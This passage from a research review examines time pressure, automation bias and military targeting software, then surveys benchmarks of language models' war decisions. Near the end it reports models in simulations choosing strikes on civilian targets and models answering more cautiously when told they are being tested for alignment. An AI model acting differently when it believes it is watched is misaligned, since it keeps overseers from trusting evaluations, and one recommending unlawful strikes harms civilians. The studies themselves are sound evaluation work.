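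Testing whether time pressure worsens people's judgement requires a task with a right answer. Tinghög and colleagues used one to check that time pressure affected people's thinking. They asked a separate group to imagine that drawing a coloured jellybean would win them five euros, and to choose between a bowl of 100 with 9 percent coloured and a bowl of 10 with 10 percent coloured, which gives better odds. Although a deadline had barely changed the moral verdicts, 33.8 percent of those who had seven seconds chose the large bowl, against 18.3 percent of those who had to wait 20 seconds.

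*Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* comes closer to showing a moral mistake. People played a game in which partners could cooperate or cheat, and could then punish each other. Under time pressure, players who had been fair punished cheats less, partners who had cooperated received more punishment, and people became more inclined to punish regardless of what had happened. This is worse by almost any moral standard. A game for small stakes is very different from a military strike, but the players had to direct harm at the people who deserved it, which is closer to the duty of distinction than anything in a trolley problem.

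Time pressure does not always make people appear less moral. Zhang and Huang (2026), in *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making*, presented 150 people with everyday scenarios in which someone needed their help while they were busy with something important. Participants who had 3 seconds or 1.9 seconds to decide said they would help more often than those with no limit, but they did not have to act on their answers. When Tinghög and colleagues let people keep real money or give it to charity, 44.1 percent of the choices made within seven seconds were gifts, little different from the 46.3 percent among slower choices.

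### Why the dilemmas leave out doubt

In the footbridge dilemma used in Tinghög and colleagues' experiment, participants know that if they push the stranger, the stranger will die and the five workmen will live. They don't have to judge whether the brakes have really failed or whether there are people on the track. They can choose only between two answers, so they can't wait, shout a warning or look for another way. The officer with the warehouse file doesn't have their certainty about the facts, but she does have those other options.

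A small calculation shows how much this leaves out. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the crates hold rockets, which would kill 20 people if not destroyed, and a strike would kill four civilians whatever the crates hold. If we count only lives, which is cruder than the law's test, an immediate strike saves 0.6 × 20 − 4 = 8 lives on average. If the officer could first call someone who can see into the crates, she would strike only if there were rockets, which would save 0.6 × (20 − 4) = 9.6 lives on average. The call would save 1.6 more lives on average if it caused no delay, and she should make it as long as the chance that rockets in the crates would be fired in the meantime is below one in six.

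If the file stipulated that the crates hold rockets, the call would be useless. Trolley problems stipulate their facts in this way, so someone who answers one in three seconds has not skipped any checking. The mostly null results on dilemmas are therefore weak evidence that rushed officers will do their job as well as unrushed ones. At most, they suggest that haste will not systematically change how officers weigh one life against another once the facts are agreed.

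### Police officers and cadets

Few of the people in these experiments have probably made decisions about using force. Zheng, Wang and Tian (2025), in *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, used dilemmas about military commanders who could sacrifice a relative for the greater good. Participants who were also memorising a difficult pattern chose the group over the individual more often. But briefly imagining oneself as a commander does not replace experience of command.

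Research on people who carry weapons tends to concern split-second shooting or exhaustion. In *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012) had 36 police officers react to video suspects who either drew a gun or surrendered. In some rounds, a device could fire small plastic bullets back at the officers. This threat made them more likely to shoot, including at suspects who were surrendering, whereas Greene's theory would predict more restraint under strain. However, the officers were frightened as well as rushed, while the staff of a targeting cell do not face return fire in the few seconds before they approve a file.

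Tiredness may be the more relevant problem for planners. Olsen, Pallesen and Eid (2010), in *The Impact of Partial Sleep Deprivation on Moral Reasoning in Military Officers*, tested 71 Norwegian officer cadets both when rested and after several days of very little sleep. When tired, the cadets reasoned less from principles and relied more on rules. That might do little harm where the rules are good, but there is no rule for proportionality that an officer can look up. A staff that works through the night to keep up with the queue is both tired and under time pressure, a combination that neither of these experiments tested.

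### When fast intuition deserves trust

The best case for quick judgement comes from Gary Klein, a psychologist who began interviewing experienced fire commanders in the 1980s. They told him they rarely compared options, though he had expected them to weigh a few. A commander recognised a fire as a type he had met before and thought of a response that usually worked. He ran through it in his head and, if he saw no problems, gave the order. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. In one of his cases, a lieutenant felt uneasy because a kitchen fire was too quiet and the room too hot, and he pulled his crew out just before the floor collapsed into a burning basement that nobody had known about.

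Klein also studied a case that resembles the rocket launcher. Near the end of the 1991 Gulf War, an officer on the British destroyer HMS *Gloucester* saw a radar contact that could have been an Iraqi missile or a returning American aircraft. He felt sure almost at once that it was a missile, and he fired. He was right, though he could not properly explain how he had known. Interviews like these rely on memory, and people are more eager to retell a hunch that saved a ship than one that killed a friendly pilot. Still, it would be unreasonable to expect an officer in that position to deliberate for an hour.

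Klein later worked with Daniel Kahneman, best known for cataloguing the errors of intuition, to find out where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's hunch. The setting must be regular enough that the cues the expert notices predict what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. The expert's confidence does not prove that either condition holds.

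Missile defence meets the first condition fairly well, because missile flight follows physical laws, and exercises can supply much of the practice. Spotting a launcher may meet both conditions, at least until the enemy starts using decoys. Analysts see many military vehicles, and a second explosion after a strike suggests that the vehicle was carrying rockets.

Judging whether civilians are in a building is much less promising. People's routines differ from town to town and change when the fighting gets closer. Feedback is also poor because an aerial picture of a collapsed roof does not show who was underneath. The staff who saw a man drag a "heavy object" in Ramadi could not have learned from the same footage that the object was a child.

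Officers may also get no feedback on their decisions. An officer who rejects a strike on the warehouse may never find out whether the crates held flour, and so whether she was too cautious. If she approves it and nobody counts the dead, she can't learn whether she approves strikes too quickly. The pace of the Iran war gave US staffs a great deal of practice, but practice without feedback mostly makes people faster and more confident. A veteran who gets to know an opaque system, as Wood and Rebera recommend, has the same problem unless someone tells him when the system was wrong.

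An officer can never get feedback on whether four deaths are excessive, even if investigators establish every fact about the strike. She can still get better at this judgement by arguing through hard cases with lawyers and colleagues, and she may come to make it quickly. She would then be relying on arguments she had already had, and she would need enough time to notice when a new case was different.

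## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's errors

An officer using Maven sees a machine's recommendation, unlike the participants in the trolley experiments. Much of the case for having her approve each strike depends on what she does when that recommendation is wrong. Automation bias may lead her to accept it. She can also make the opposite error and overrule the software when it is right, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

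### How to count the errors

An error of commission means acting on wrong advice, for example approving a strike because the software has labelled a bread van as a rocket launcher. An error of omission means missing something that the software did not flag, for example when a family walks into a warehouse yard and nobody looks because no box appears around them on the screen.

To test for errors of commission, experimenters usually ask people for their own answer, show them a recommendation that is sometimes wrong, and let them change their answer. The error rate depends heavily on whether the experimenter divides by all the recommendations or only the wrong ones. Suppose an officer sees 100 recommendations, ten of them wrong, and follows five of the wrong ones. Her error rate is 5 percent of all recommendations but 50 percent of the wrong ones. The first figure would fall if the software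 improved, even if she paid no more attention, so only the second shows how well she catches its mistakes.

Testing for omission requires a different design, in which the machine fails to report an event. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick did this with a simulated flight task in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). People with a reliable but imperfect aid did worse at monitoring than people without one, partly because they missed events the aid had not announced.

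Much of the early research concerned flying. In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot then at MIT, applied this research to military command. She advised against highly automated decisions where time is short and the aid can be wrong. Her paper relied on other people's research, and nobody ran large experiments on the question with military participants for another two decades.

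### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft. In the five easier rounds, the aircraft's features were partly hidden and participants had 10 seconds to answer. In the five harder rounds, a feature was completely hidden and they had 7 seconds.

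After most answers, participants received advice from a "team member", which was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Some of these advisers were described as having completed extensive testing and training, and others as still going through it. The advice was right or wrong at random, regardless of the description. Participants could then keep their answer or change it.

Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from AI, the rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. In Horowitz and Kahn's model, it was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with some and 16 percent for those with the most. They compare this curve to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. They suggest that complete novices distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and experts trust it about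 as much as they should.

The curve shows who listens to AI, but it can't by itself show who listens too much, because changing an answer is not always a mistake. These participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured the errors more directly. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted only the easier rounds, where a participant could check the advice against the picture.

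| Easier rounds with AI advice | Matched public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed a correct answer to follow wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Same error, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not change their answer when the advice was correct | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The second and third rows describe the same mistakes. The 9.0 percent is a share of all rounds with AI advice, but the advice was wrong in only about half of them. Dividing 143 by half of 1,592 gives 18 percent for the public, and the same calculation gives just under 8 percent for the cadets. Kahn and colleagues' adjusted figures also allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI, but most of the increase comes from the smaller denominator. Either way, the cadets followed wrong advice less than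 half as often as the public.

The last row is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues label it algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups were more prone to this than to automation bias. But 702 people had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in about four-ninths of them, which comes to 1,560 rounds with advice. The 1,592 must therefore include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. Someone who was already right had no reason to change her answer when the AI agreed, yet she seems to count as having rejected good advice. If half of the advice was correct, the public "rejected" about 90 percent of it, which is hard to believe as a measure of distrust. Kahn and colleagues warn that the measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. Algorithm aversion does happen, and they cite the crew of the USS *Vincennes* in 1988, but this experiment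 does not show how common it is.

Agreement between the participant and the AI also affects the other figures. When wrong advice confirmed a wrong answer, the participant had no correct answer to abandon, so 18.2 and 8.3 percent probably understate how often people who were right gave way when the AI contradicted them.

The cadets still did better than the public after adjustment for knowledge of AI, attitudes towards it and skill at recognising the aircraft. Of the 236 cadets, 33 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, compared with 25 of the original 9,000 people. The cadets on balance disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed. In the five practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, against 52 percent for the public. This is a crude test of skill, so differences in skill may still explain part of the gap.

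Kahn and colleagues suspect that West Point's training explains the difference, but they say they can't prove it. Every cadet had the training, so there were no untrained cadets to compare them with. The public came from nine countries and answered in 2022, mostly or entirely before ChatGPT, whereas the cadets were at an American academy and answered three years later. Kahn and colleagues argue that the delay hardly matters because recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. That is reasonable for recognising aircraft, but less so for how people treat advice from an AI. The experiment also could not test for omission, because participants never had a chance to notice something the machine had missed.

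The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for advisers described as extensively tested as for those described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues consider the cadets' preference for tested advisers sensible because a tested system deserves more trust. In the experiment, however, advice labeled as coming from a tested system was as random as the rest. Relying on such a label protects an officer only to the extent that the testing behind it was sound.

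### Advice that people cannot check

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports far more deference. In two experiments, one with 135 people in a laboratory and one with 423 online, participants took part in a drone warfare simulation. They saw eight grey pictures, one after another, for 0.65 seconds each. Four had a symbol for enemies and four had a symbol for civilians. One of the pictures then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded participants that mistakes could kill children.

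The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and its opinions were random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. Their accuracy fell from 72 percent before hearing from the robot to 54 percent after it disagreed in the first experiment, and from 65 to 41 percent in the second.

Participants had some reason to defer to the robot. Those who did were mostly unsure to begin with. In the first experiment, they had rated their confidence at about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept their answers. In the second, participants rated the robot as better at the task than they were. Deferring would have been sensible if they were right about that, and nobody told them afterwards whether they or the robot had given the correct answer.

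The participants' only clue was how often the robot disagreed with them. If a participant is right 72 percent of the time, a robot is right 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which is 0.72 × 0.10 + 0.28 × 0.90, or about 32 percent of the time. The robot in the experiment disagreed half the time. Over twelve rounds, that is about six disagreements instead of four, a difference hardly anyone would notice.

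Holbrook's participants had no time limit for the final decision, but extra time was of little use because the symbol had disappeared and they had nothing left to examine. The West Point cadets had only seconds, but they could compare the aircraft with a guide. Being able to check the evidence may explain more of the difference between the two studies than the cadets' military background does. An officer who can replay the drone video behind a yellow box is in the cadets' position, while one who sees only a ranked list of scored targets is closer to Holbrook's participants, however long she has.

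The comparison is loose because Holbrook and colleagues did not test soldiers or model their task on real target identification. They wanted people to feel that the stakes were grave and the facts uncertain.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, an Australian study by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, found no detectable deference to the AI. In 2024, 81 officer cadets operated a simulated remote gun to protect soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. They watched clips of about 20 seconds, each showing a stranger carrying either a gun or something harmless, such as a camera. The cadets had orders to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had boxes and labels that imitated the output of object-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong.

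Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to whether the cadets chose correctly. The briefing had warned them that labels could be wrong, so they may have ignored the labels altogether. They could also see the stranger for themselves.

Ignoring the labels protected the cadets from bad advice but also deprived them of good advice that they needed. The published estimates imply that, in the higher-resolution clips of a man coming out of a cabin, cadets chose correctly about nine times in ten when he had a rifle but shot him about seven times in ten when he had a camera. Correct labels did not measurably reduce these mistaken shootings, although an experiment with 81 people could easily miss a modest benefit.

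### Trust in a machine and trust in a person

Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a decision-support system used for military targeting for *Black Box Warfare* (2026), the study closest to real targeting. They tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially when many civilians were at risk. The difference disappeared when participants had more detailed information about the target.

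In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, an essay about his team's results, Shereshevsky (2026) criticizes legal scholars for repeatedly assuming automation bias in targeting without evidence. The team found no evidence of this bias, but he stresses that theirs is a single study with clear limits.

The complaint is fair, and the study is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically trust a computer more than a colleague. It is much weaker evidence that they catch a computer's mistakes, because it compared approval rates for the two sources, and people could approve fewer of the AI's targets while still letting most of the bad ones through. It is also unclear that the soldiers' reluctance was a fault. If the two sources were equally good, the soldiers were inconsistent, but perhaps they believed the human analysts too readily. The extra detail brought approvals of AI-recommended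 strikes into line with the others, but whether that was an improvement depends on whether those strikes should have been approved.

People may resist a machine's moral advice even more. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants with a robot adviser often doubted that it understood right and wrong. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. None of them reported following it blindly, but people who defer without thinking are unlikely to report it. Targeting software also seldom presents its output as moral advice. It might label a building a rocket store and estimate that four civilians are likely to die, and an officer who would never take moral advice from a computer may still accept both as facts.

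Senior officers also distinguish between AI systems more than the simplest warnings suggest. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment from October 2023 that surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read nine descriptions of an imaginary AI system in a large war and rated their trust in the system after each one. A computer randomly combined nine features in each description, including the system's purpose, its precision, how much control people kept, and how many civilians died. Because the combinations were random, the average difference in trust between descriptions with and without a feature shows how much that feature mattered.

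On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest level of civilian deaths lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest. Full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with shared control. The highest level of precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with the lowest level tested, and international regulation raised it by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference, so fear of falling behind does not seem to make these officers trust a system more.

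Lushenko argues that this contradicts scholars who portray soldiers as deferring uncritically to machines. It does contradict the idea that soldiers' opinions of machines are uncritical. But his survey measured stated trust, and he acknowledges that it could not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis. The descriptions also told the officers how precise the system was and how many civilians it had killed. In practice, an officer reviewing a list of targets has to take the system's precision on trust and cannot know before a strike how many civilians it will kill.

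### What hurry adds

None of the experiments so far isolates the effect of time. The West Point cadets all had a deadline, while Holbrook's participants had no deadline for their final choice. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft and came last.

An older experiment from Cummings's laboratory at MIT did vary time pressure. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues gave 16 people, most of them students, five minutes to match missiles with missions, either by hand or by pressing a button for a computer-generated plan. In the pressured version, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to replan. The odds of using the button doubled (95 percent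 confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42), and the quality of the plans did not measurably fall.

Relying on the computer was reasonable here because its plans never broke a firm rule, although they were usually not the best available. The top performer under pressure took the computer's plan and then reassigned a pair of missiles. The machine did the tedious part and the person improved the result, a small example of what supporters of decision support hope for. Other participants said afterwards that they should have used the button but had been under too much pressure to think of it.

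Later research with modern AI suggests the same, though it comes from civilian tasks. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), participants judged tissue samples with AI advice. Their average reliance on the advice was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). Their confidence barely changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 out of 5, so they do not seem to have felt less sure of their answers when they relied more on the AI.

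*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports that people under time pressure relied more on AI advice, became worse at telling when to take it, and were slightly less accurate. When participants stood to lose money instead, they spent 40 percent longer on their first answer and 10 percent longer considering the advice. An officer feels both pressures, since she may be late or wrong. If her headquarters reports cycle times every month and seldom investigates its strikes, time pressure is likely to weigh more.

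The newer studies support the older finding that people rely on a machine more when they are hurried. The effects are modest, and none of these experiments measured them in officers reviewing strikes, who have minutes rather than seconds to decide but may have hundreds of files to get through.

The standard design, in which people answer before they see the machine's answer, may also make them look more independent than they are at work. The studies of the West Point cadets and Holbrook's participants both used it. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) notes that this order slows people down and that earlier research found it reduces over-reliance. In Maven, the analyst sees the yellow box from the start. The Australian cadets also saw the labels with the picture and were not swayed, but they had a clear view and a warning.

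### Reliability and training

Better software may not stop people from missing its errors. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had 18 people choose which units should attack which targets with help from an automated aid. Good advice made them faster. When the aid was usually right, its occasional mistakes did more damage if it had recommended a decision than if it had only organised the information. When it was wrong more often, both forms of help did harm.

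That experiment is small and nearly twenty years old, but later work supports its main lesson, that people who rarely see a machine fail stop looking for failures. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

To some extent, people are right to check less as software becomes more accurate. If a careful check takes ten minutes and the software is wrong on one file in five, an analyst who catches every error finds one every 50 minutes on average. If the software is wrong on one file in twenty, she finds one every 200 minutes, and her time may be better spent elsewhere. Checking less becomes a bias only when people cut back more than the improvement in accuracy justifies.

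If one program is wrong on 200 of 1,000 files and wary staff catch 80 percent of the mistakes, 40 get through. If a better program is wrong on only 50, but the staff have come to trust it and catch just 20 percent, 40 still get through. The better program therefore still lets fewer mistakes through unless the catch rate falls that far, but the staff now catch 10 mistakes instead of 160. If the headquarters uses the better program to process 5,000 files instead of 1,000, 200 mistakes get through.

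These calculations assume that errors are random. But an old map or a mislabelled building can cause many errors at once, and staff who have seen hundreds of correct files in a row are poorly prepared to catch them.

Training is the most hopeful explanation for the cadets' results, but it could make people either more or less sceptical of a machine. One participant in the MIT experiment was an experienced US Air Force officer who had designed flight plans with computers for years. He had been trained to trust the automation and accepted its plans as "good enough" with little further checking, which was the right decision with that particular program. The West Point cadets had learned to be more sceptical, but a new posting could teach them to trust automation as he did. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an organisation's standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than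 its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors are the organisation's, and an experiment on individuals would not detect them.

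## Trials with military staffs and tests of the models that advise them

Errors caused by a headquarters' procedures should be easier to find in an exercise, where a whole staff works through a scenario with the software. The US Army and Air Force have both run such exercises, and supporters of AI in targeting often cite them. The published results mostly concern how fast the staffs worked and how much they produced.

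### Twenty people and two thousand

Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) compares 20 people using Maven with a 2003 cell of more than 2,000. It traces how the 18th Airborne Corps and a group of software companies developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised finding possible targets, selecting the lawful ones, ranking them, assigning them to units and firing. They started with simulations and worked up to firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, and watched one exercise in June 2023.

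She writes that the corps showed it could "match the performance" of the 2003 cell, but she does not define performance, which could mean targets per day, minutes per target or something else. She gives no error rate for either group and no figures for civilian harm. These gaps are understandable, because her subject was how the army bought and built the software and she thought it inappropriate to publish details of its use. But they make the comparison weak evidence about the quality of either group's decisions.

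The two headcounts may also measure different things. Probasco writes that the 2003 cell "benefitted from" its larger staff, while her figure for the corps seems to leave out the company engineers who worked with the soldiers during exercises.

Later accounts contain stronger claims. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the small team did the work of the large one in 2022, an earlier date than some other accounts give. They also write that the corps's first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well.

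Probasco is also the source for the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, which Army leaders hoped firing units would reach. She does not report that any did. The total includes targets that soldiers dismiss as well as those they choose, a distinction left out of the Army Times headline *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets per hour*. If a cell of 20 made all 1,000 decisions, each could take 72 seconds of one person's time. That is plenty of time to dismiss a yellow box around a tractor, but hardly enough to approve a strike on the warehouse unless someone has already reviewed the file.

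Probasco gives some evidence that users catch the software's mistakes. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. Both cases involved a general decline in performance, though, which is easier to notice than a single wrong label.

### The Air Force's sprints

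The US Air Force has published more figures. In its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), two-week experiments in Las Vegas, software teams build tools and battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, try them on simulated problems. Each 2025 sprint covered one step in planning, and a larger experiment in May 2026, called MASH, combined three steps.

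Most of the results come from the Air Force. Henley, a public affairs writer for the wing that includes the host squadron, reported on the third sprint in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Officers gave further figures to the press, which appear in *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* (Breaking Defense), *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* (The War Zone) and *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (DefenseScoop, 2026).

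| Trial | Task | Software teams | Without AI | With AI | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Recommend actions | Several | No time given | Seven times faster | Errors on par with humans |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 7 | 16 minutes | About 8 seconds | Accuracy on par with humans |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build a full plan | 7 | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | Workable plans: 97% for the best tool, 48% for humans |
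| MASH, May 2026 | All three steps | 7 | 50 to 60 minutes per task | Five or six tasks in that time | Analysis still under way |

The DASH 2 and DASH 3 times measure how long the software took to produce plans. They don't include the time an officer needs to read the plans, compare them and choose one. The MASH figures come from one captain's account of his own team.

The 97 percent result is the most impressive, but it compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports further caveats from Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trial. The organisers deliberately put the staff under stress and gave them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.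 Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which people forgot or misremembered under pressure. The company behind the best tool had reworked all the spreadsheets and text so its software could read them. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing these plans is one of 13 steps towards an order that forces can carry out.

Even so, about half of the human plans were unworkable. In war, tired people also face unfamiliar problems, and a tool that can draw on every page of the briefing could prevent some of their mistakes.

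In DASH 1, the same staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, so practice may explain part of the sevenfold gain. With AI, they also found three times as many valid solutions. If "on par" means the error rate stayed the same, they produced about three times as many bad ones too.

In DASH 2, two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). That is about 300 solutions per problem, and reading them all as they arrived would allow at most 0.6 seconds for each. One algorithm's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time, although a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 percent. At 70 percent, 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be invalid. In practice an officer would look at only a few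 near the top, so the software's ranking would largely determine the choice, much as Talbert fears.

Major General Robert Claude gave The War Zone a more modest count of ten plans from the machine and three from the humans. He said some of the machine's plans would not have worked, for instance because they used infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. He expects a person will have to check such plans for the foreseeable future.

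### What the staffs did with the time

Colonel Jonathan Zall, who worked on the sprints, told Breaking Defense that AI was freeing operators for decisions "that require moral judgement". The sprints could have tested this argument from saved time. In DASH 1, the staff with AI dealt with twice as many problems. The captain at MASH was pleased that his team could finish five or six tasks instead of one. Both staffs used at least some of the saved time to do more work, and nobody has reported whether they thought longer about any single decision.

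A later sprint came closer to the question. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the Air Force scientist Elizabeth Frost says the event showed that a well-designed team of people and machines can "free up an operator's cognitive resources", but the article gives no measurements. The organisers also changed the rules of engagement partway through the scenario, which could have shown whether anyone noticed that a plan was no longer allowed, but Henley does not report what happened.

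The published results from these trials don't report civilian harm or how many bad plans officers accepted. Henley's account of DASH 3 lists risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces among the factors the software weighed. By those criteria, a plan to hit the warehouse on time with a suitable bomb could count as workable even if the crates held flour.

The organisers could fairly easily have counted the bad plans that officers accepted, because they had already judged which plans were valid and needed only to record the officers' choices. They may have done so, since Air Force researchers collected data on performance and workload that the public articles barely describe.

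### What the models recommend

Researchers outside the military have tested the advice itself, mostly from large language models. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had each model play all six fictional countries in an air conflict lasting 14 turns. Each country could take up to three actions a turn from a list of 30, which included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Five of these were strikes on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as railway stations and power plants, and five on plainly civilian ones such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran each model 30 times, with ten runs each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

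| Model | Runs with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | About 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 (Google) | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

For civilian strikes per run, only the difference between LLaMA and Gemini was statistically reliable. The region made little difference to civilian strikes.

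Drinkall also gave each dual-use or civilian target an expected death toll, averaged from three past attacks. A bridge counted as 5 deaths and a hospital as 210. The average expected toll per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The models may drift towards harsher choices in long exchanges, or they may be responding to a war that is getting worse, as people might. Drinkall had no human players to compare them with.

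The percentages in the table make the models' behaviour look worse than it was. Six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns could take 252 actions in a run, so LLaMA's 3.47 civilian strikes are about 1.4 percent of the possible total. Choosing at random would have produced 42. Drinkall also acknowledges that a list in which half the options are strikes may have encouraged aggression. However, the list labelled targets openly, so recognising a refugee camp as civilian was much easier than telling rockets from flour.

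Newer models have replaced all three. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in January and February 2026 on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. Its compliance score is the share of legally constrained decisions in which the model recommended something lawful. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.0 percent, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.0. Three large models that anyone can download scored between 75.6 and 82.2 percent, and three small ones that can run on a laptop scored between 31.0 and 38.5 percent.

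The leading models mostly failed on subtle cases, for example by misjudging proportionality when several objectives competed. Small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are legally protected. Models that recognised the legal problem usually followed the law, so most violations seem to come from failing to recognise the problem.

Li and colleagues also found that small models complied with the law less often when they were made faster. Armies may want to compress such models to run faster on field equipment. Compressing Llama-3.2-3B cut its average decision time from 26.8 to 17.1 seconds, but its compliance fell from 31.0 to 7.5 percent. In the larger systems, explicit reasoning before the answer helped prevent violations. This reasoning also takes time, though probably far less than a human review.

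The grading is a weakness. Three language models scored the answers by majority vote, and all three were also being tested, including the two that came first and second. Military law experts wrote the checklists the graders used, which limits the room for favouritism. But the experts also had to turn proportionality into a checklist, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against deciding it mechanically. A high score therefore means that a model agreed with these experts' method, which other lawyers might dispute.

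### Knowing the rule and following it

Models do very well when they only have to state the law. For *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 519 multiple-choice questions from US military documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and ethics. They tested 21 models, many of them small or already old. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 shared the top score of 95.4 percent. Even the strong models did worse on questions about moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees.

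One question describes a strike that would probably kill 15 civilians for a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer only restates the rules on proportionality and precautions, so a model can get it right without assessing whether 15 deaths are excessive, which the commander must decide. GPT-4o illustrates the difference between restating the rules and applying them, since it scored highest on this test but chose civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulations.

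A model may also answer differently when it is told that it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. He varied five features of the decision, including the chance of success and the level of civilian casualties, which gave 32 versions. Each model answered every version ten times as written and ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added.

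That sentence lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and willingness fell in all 20 models. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 models without the sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12 once it was added. This was mostly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. The average weight on civilian casualties, relative to the spread of each model's answers, barely changed.

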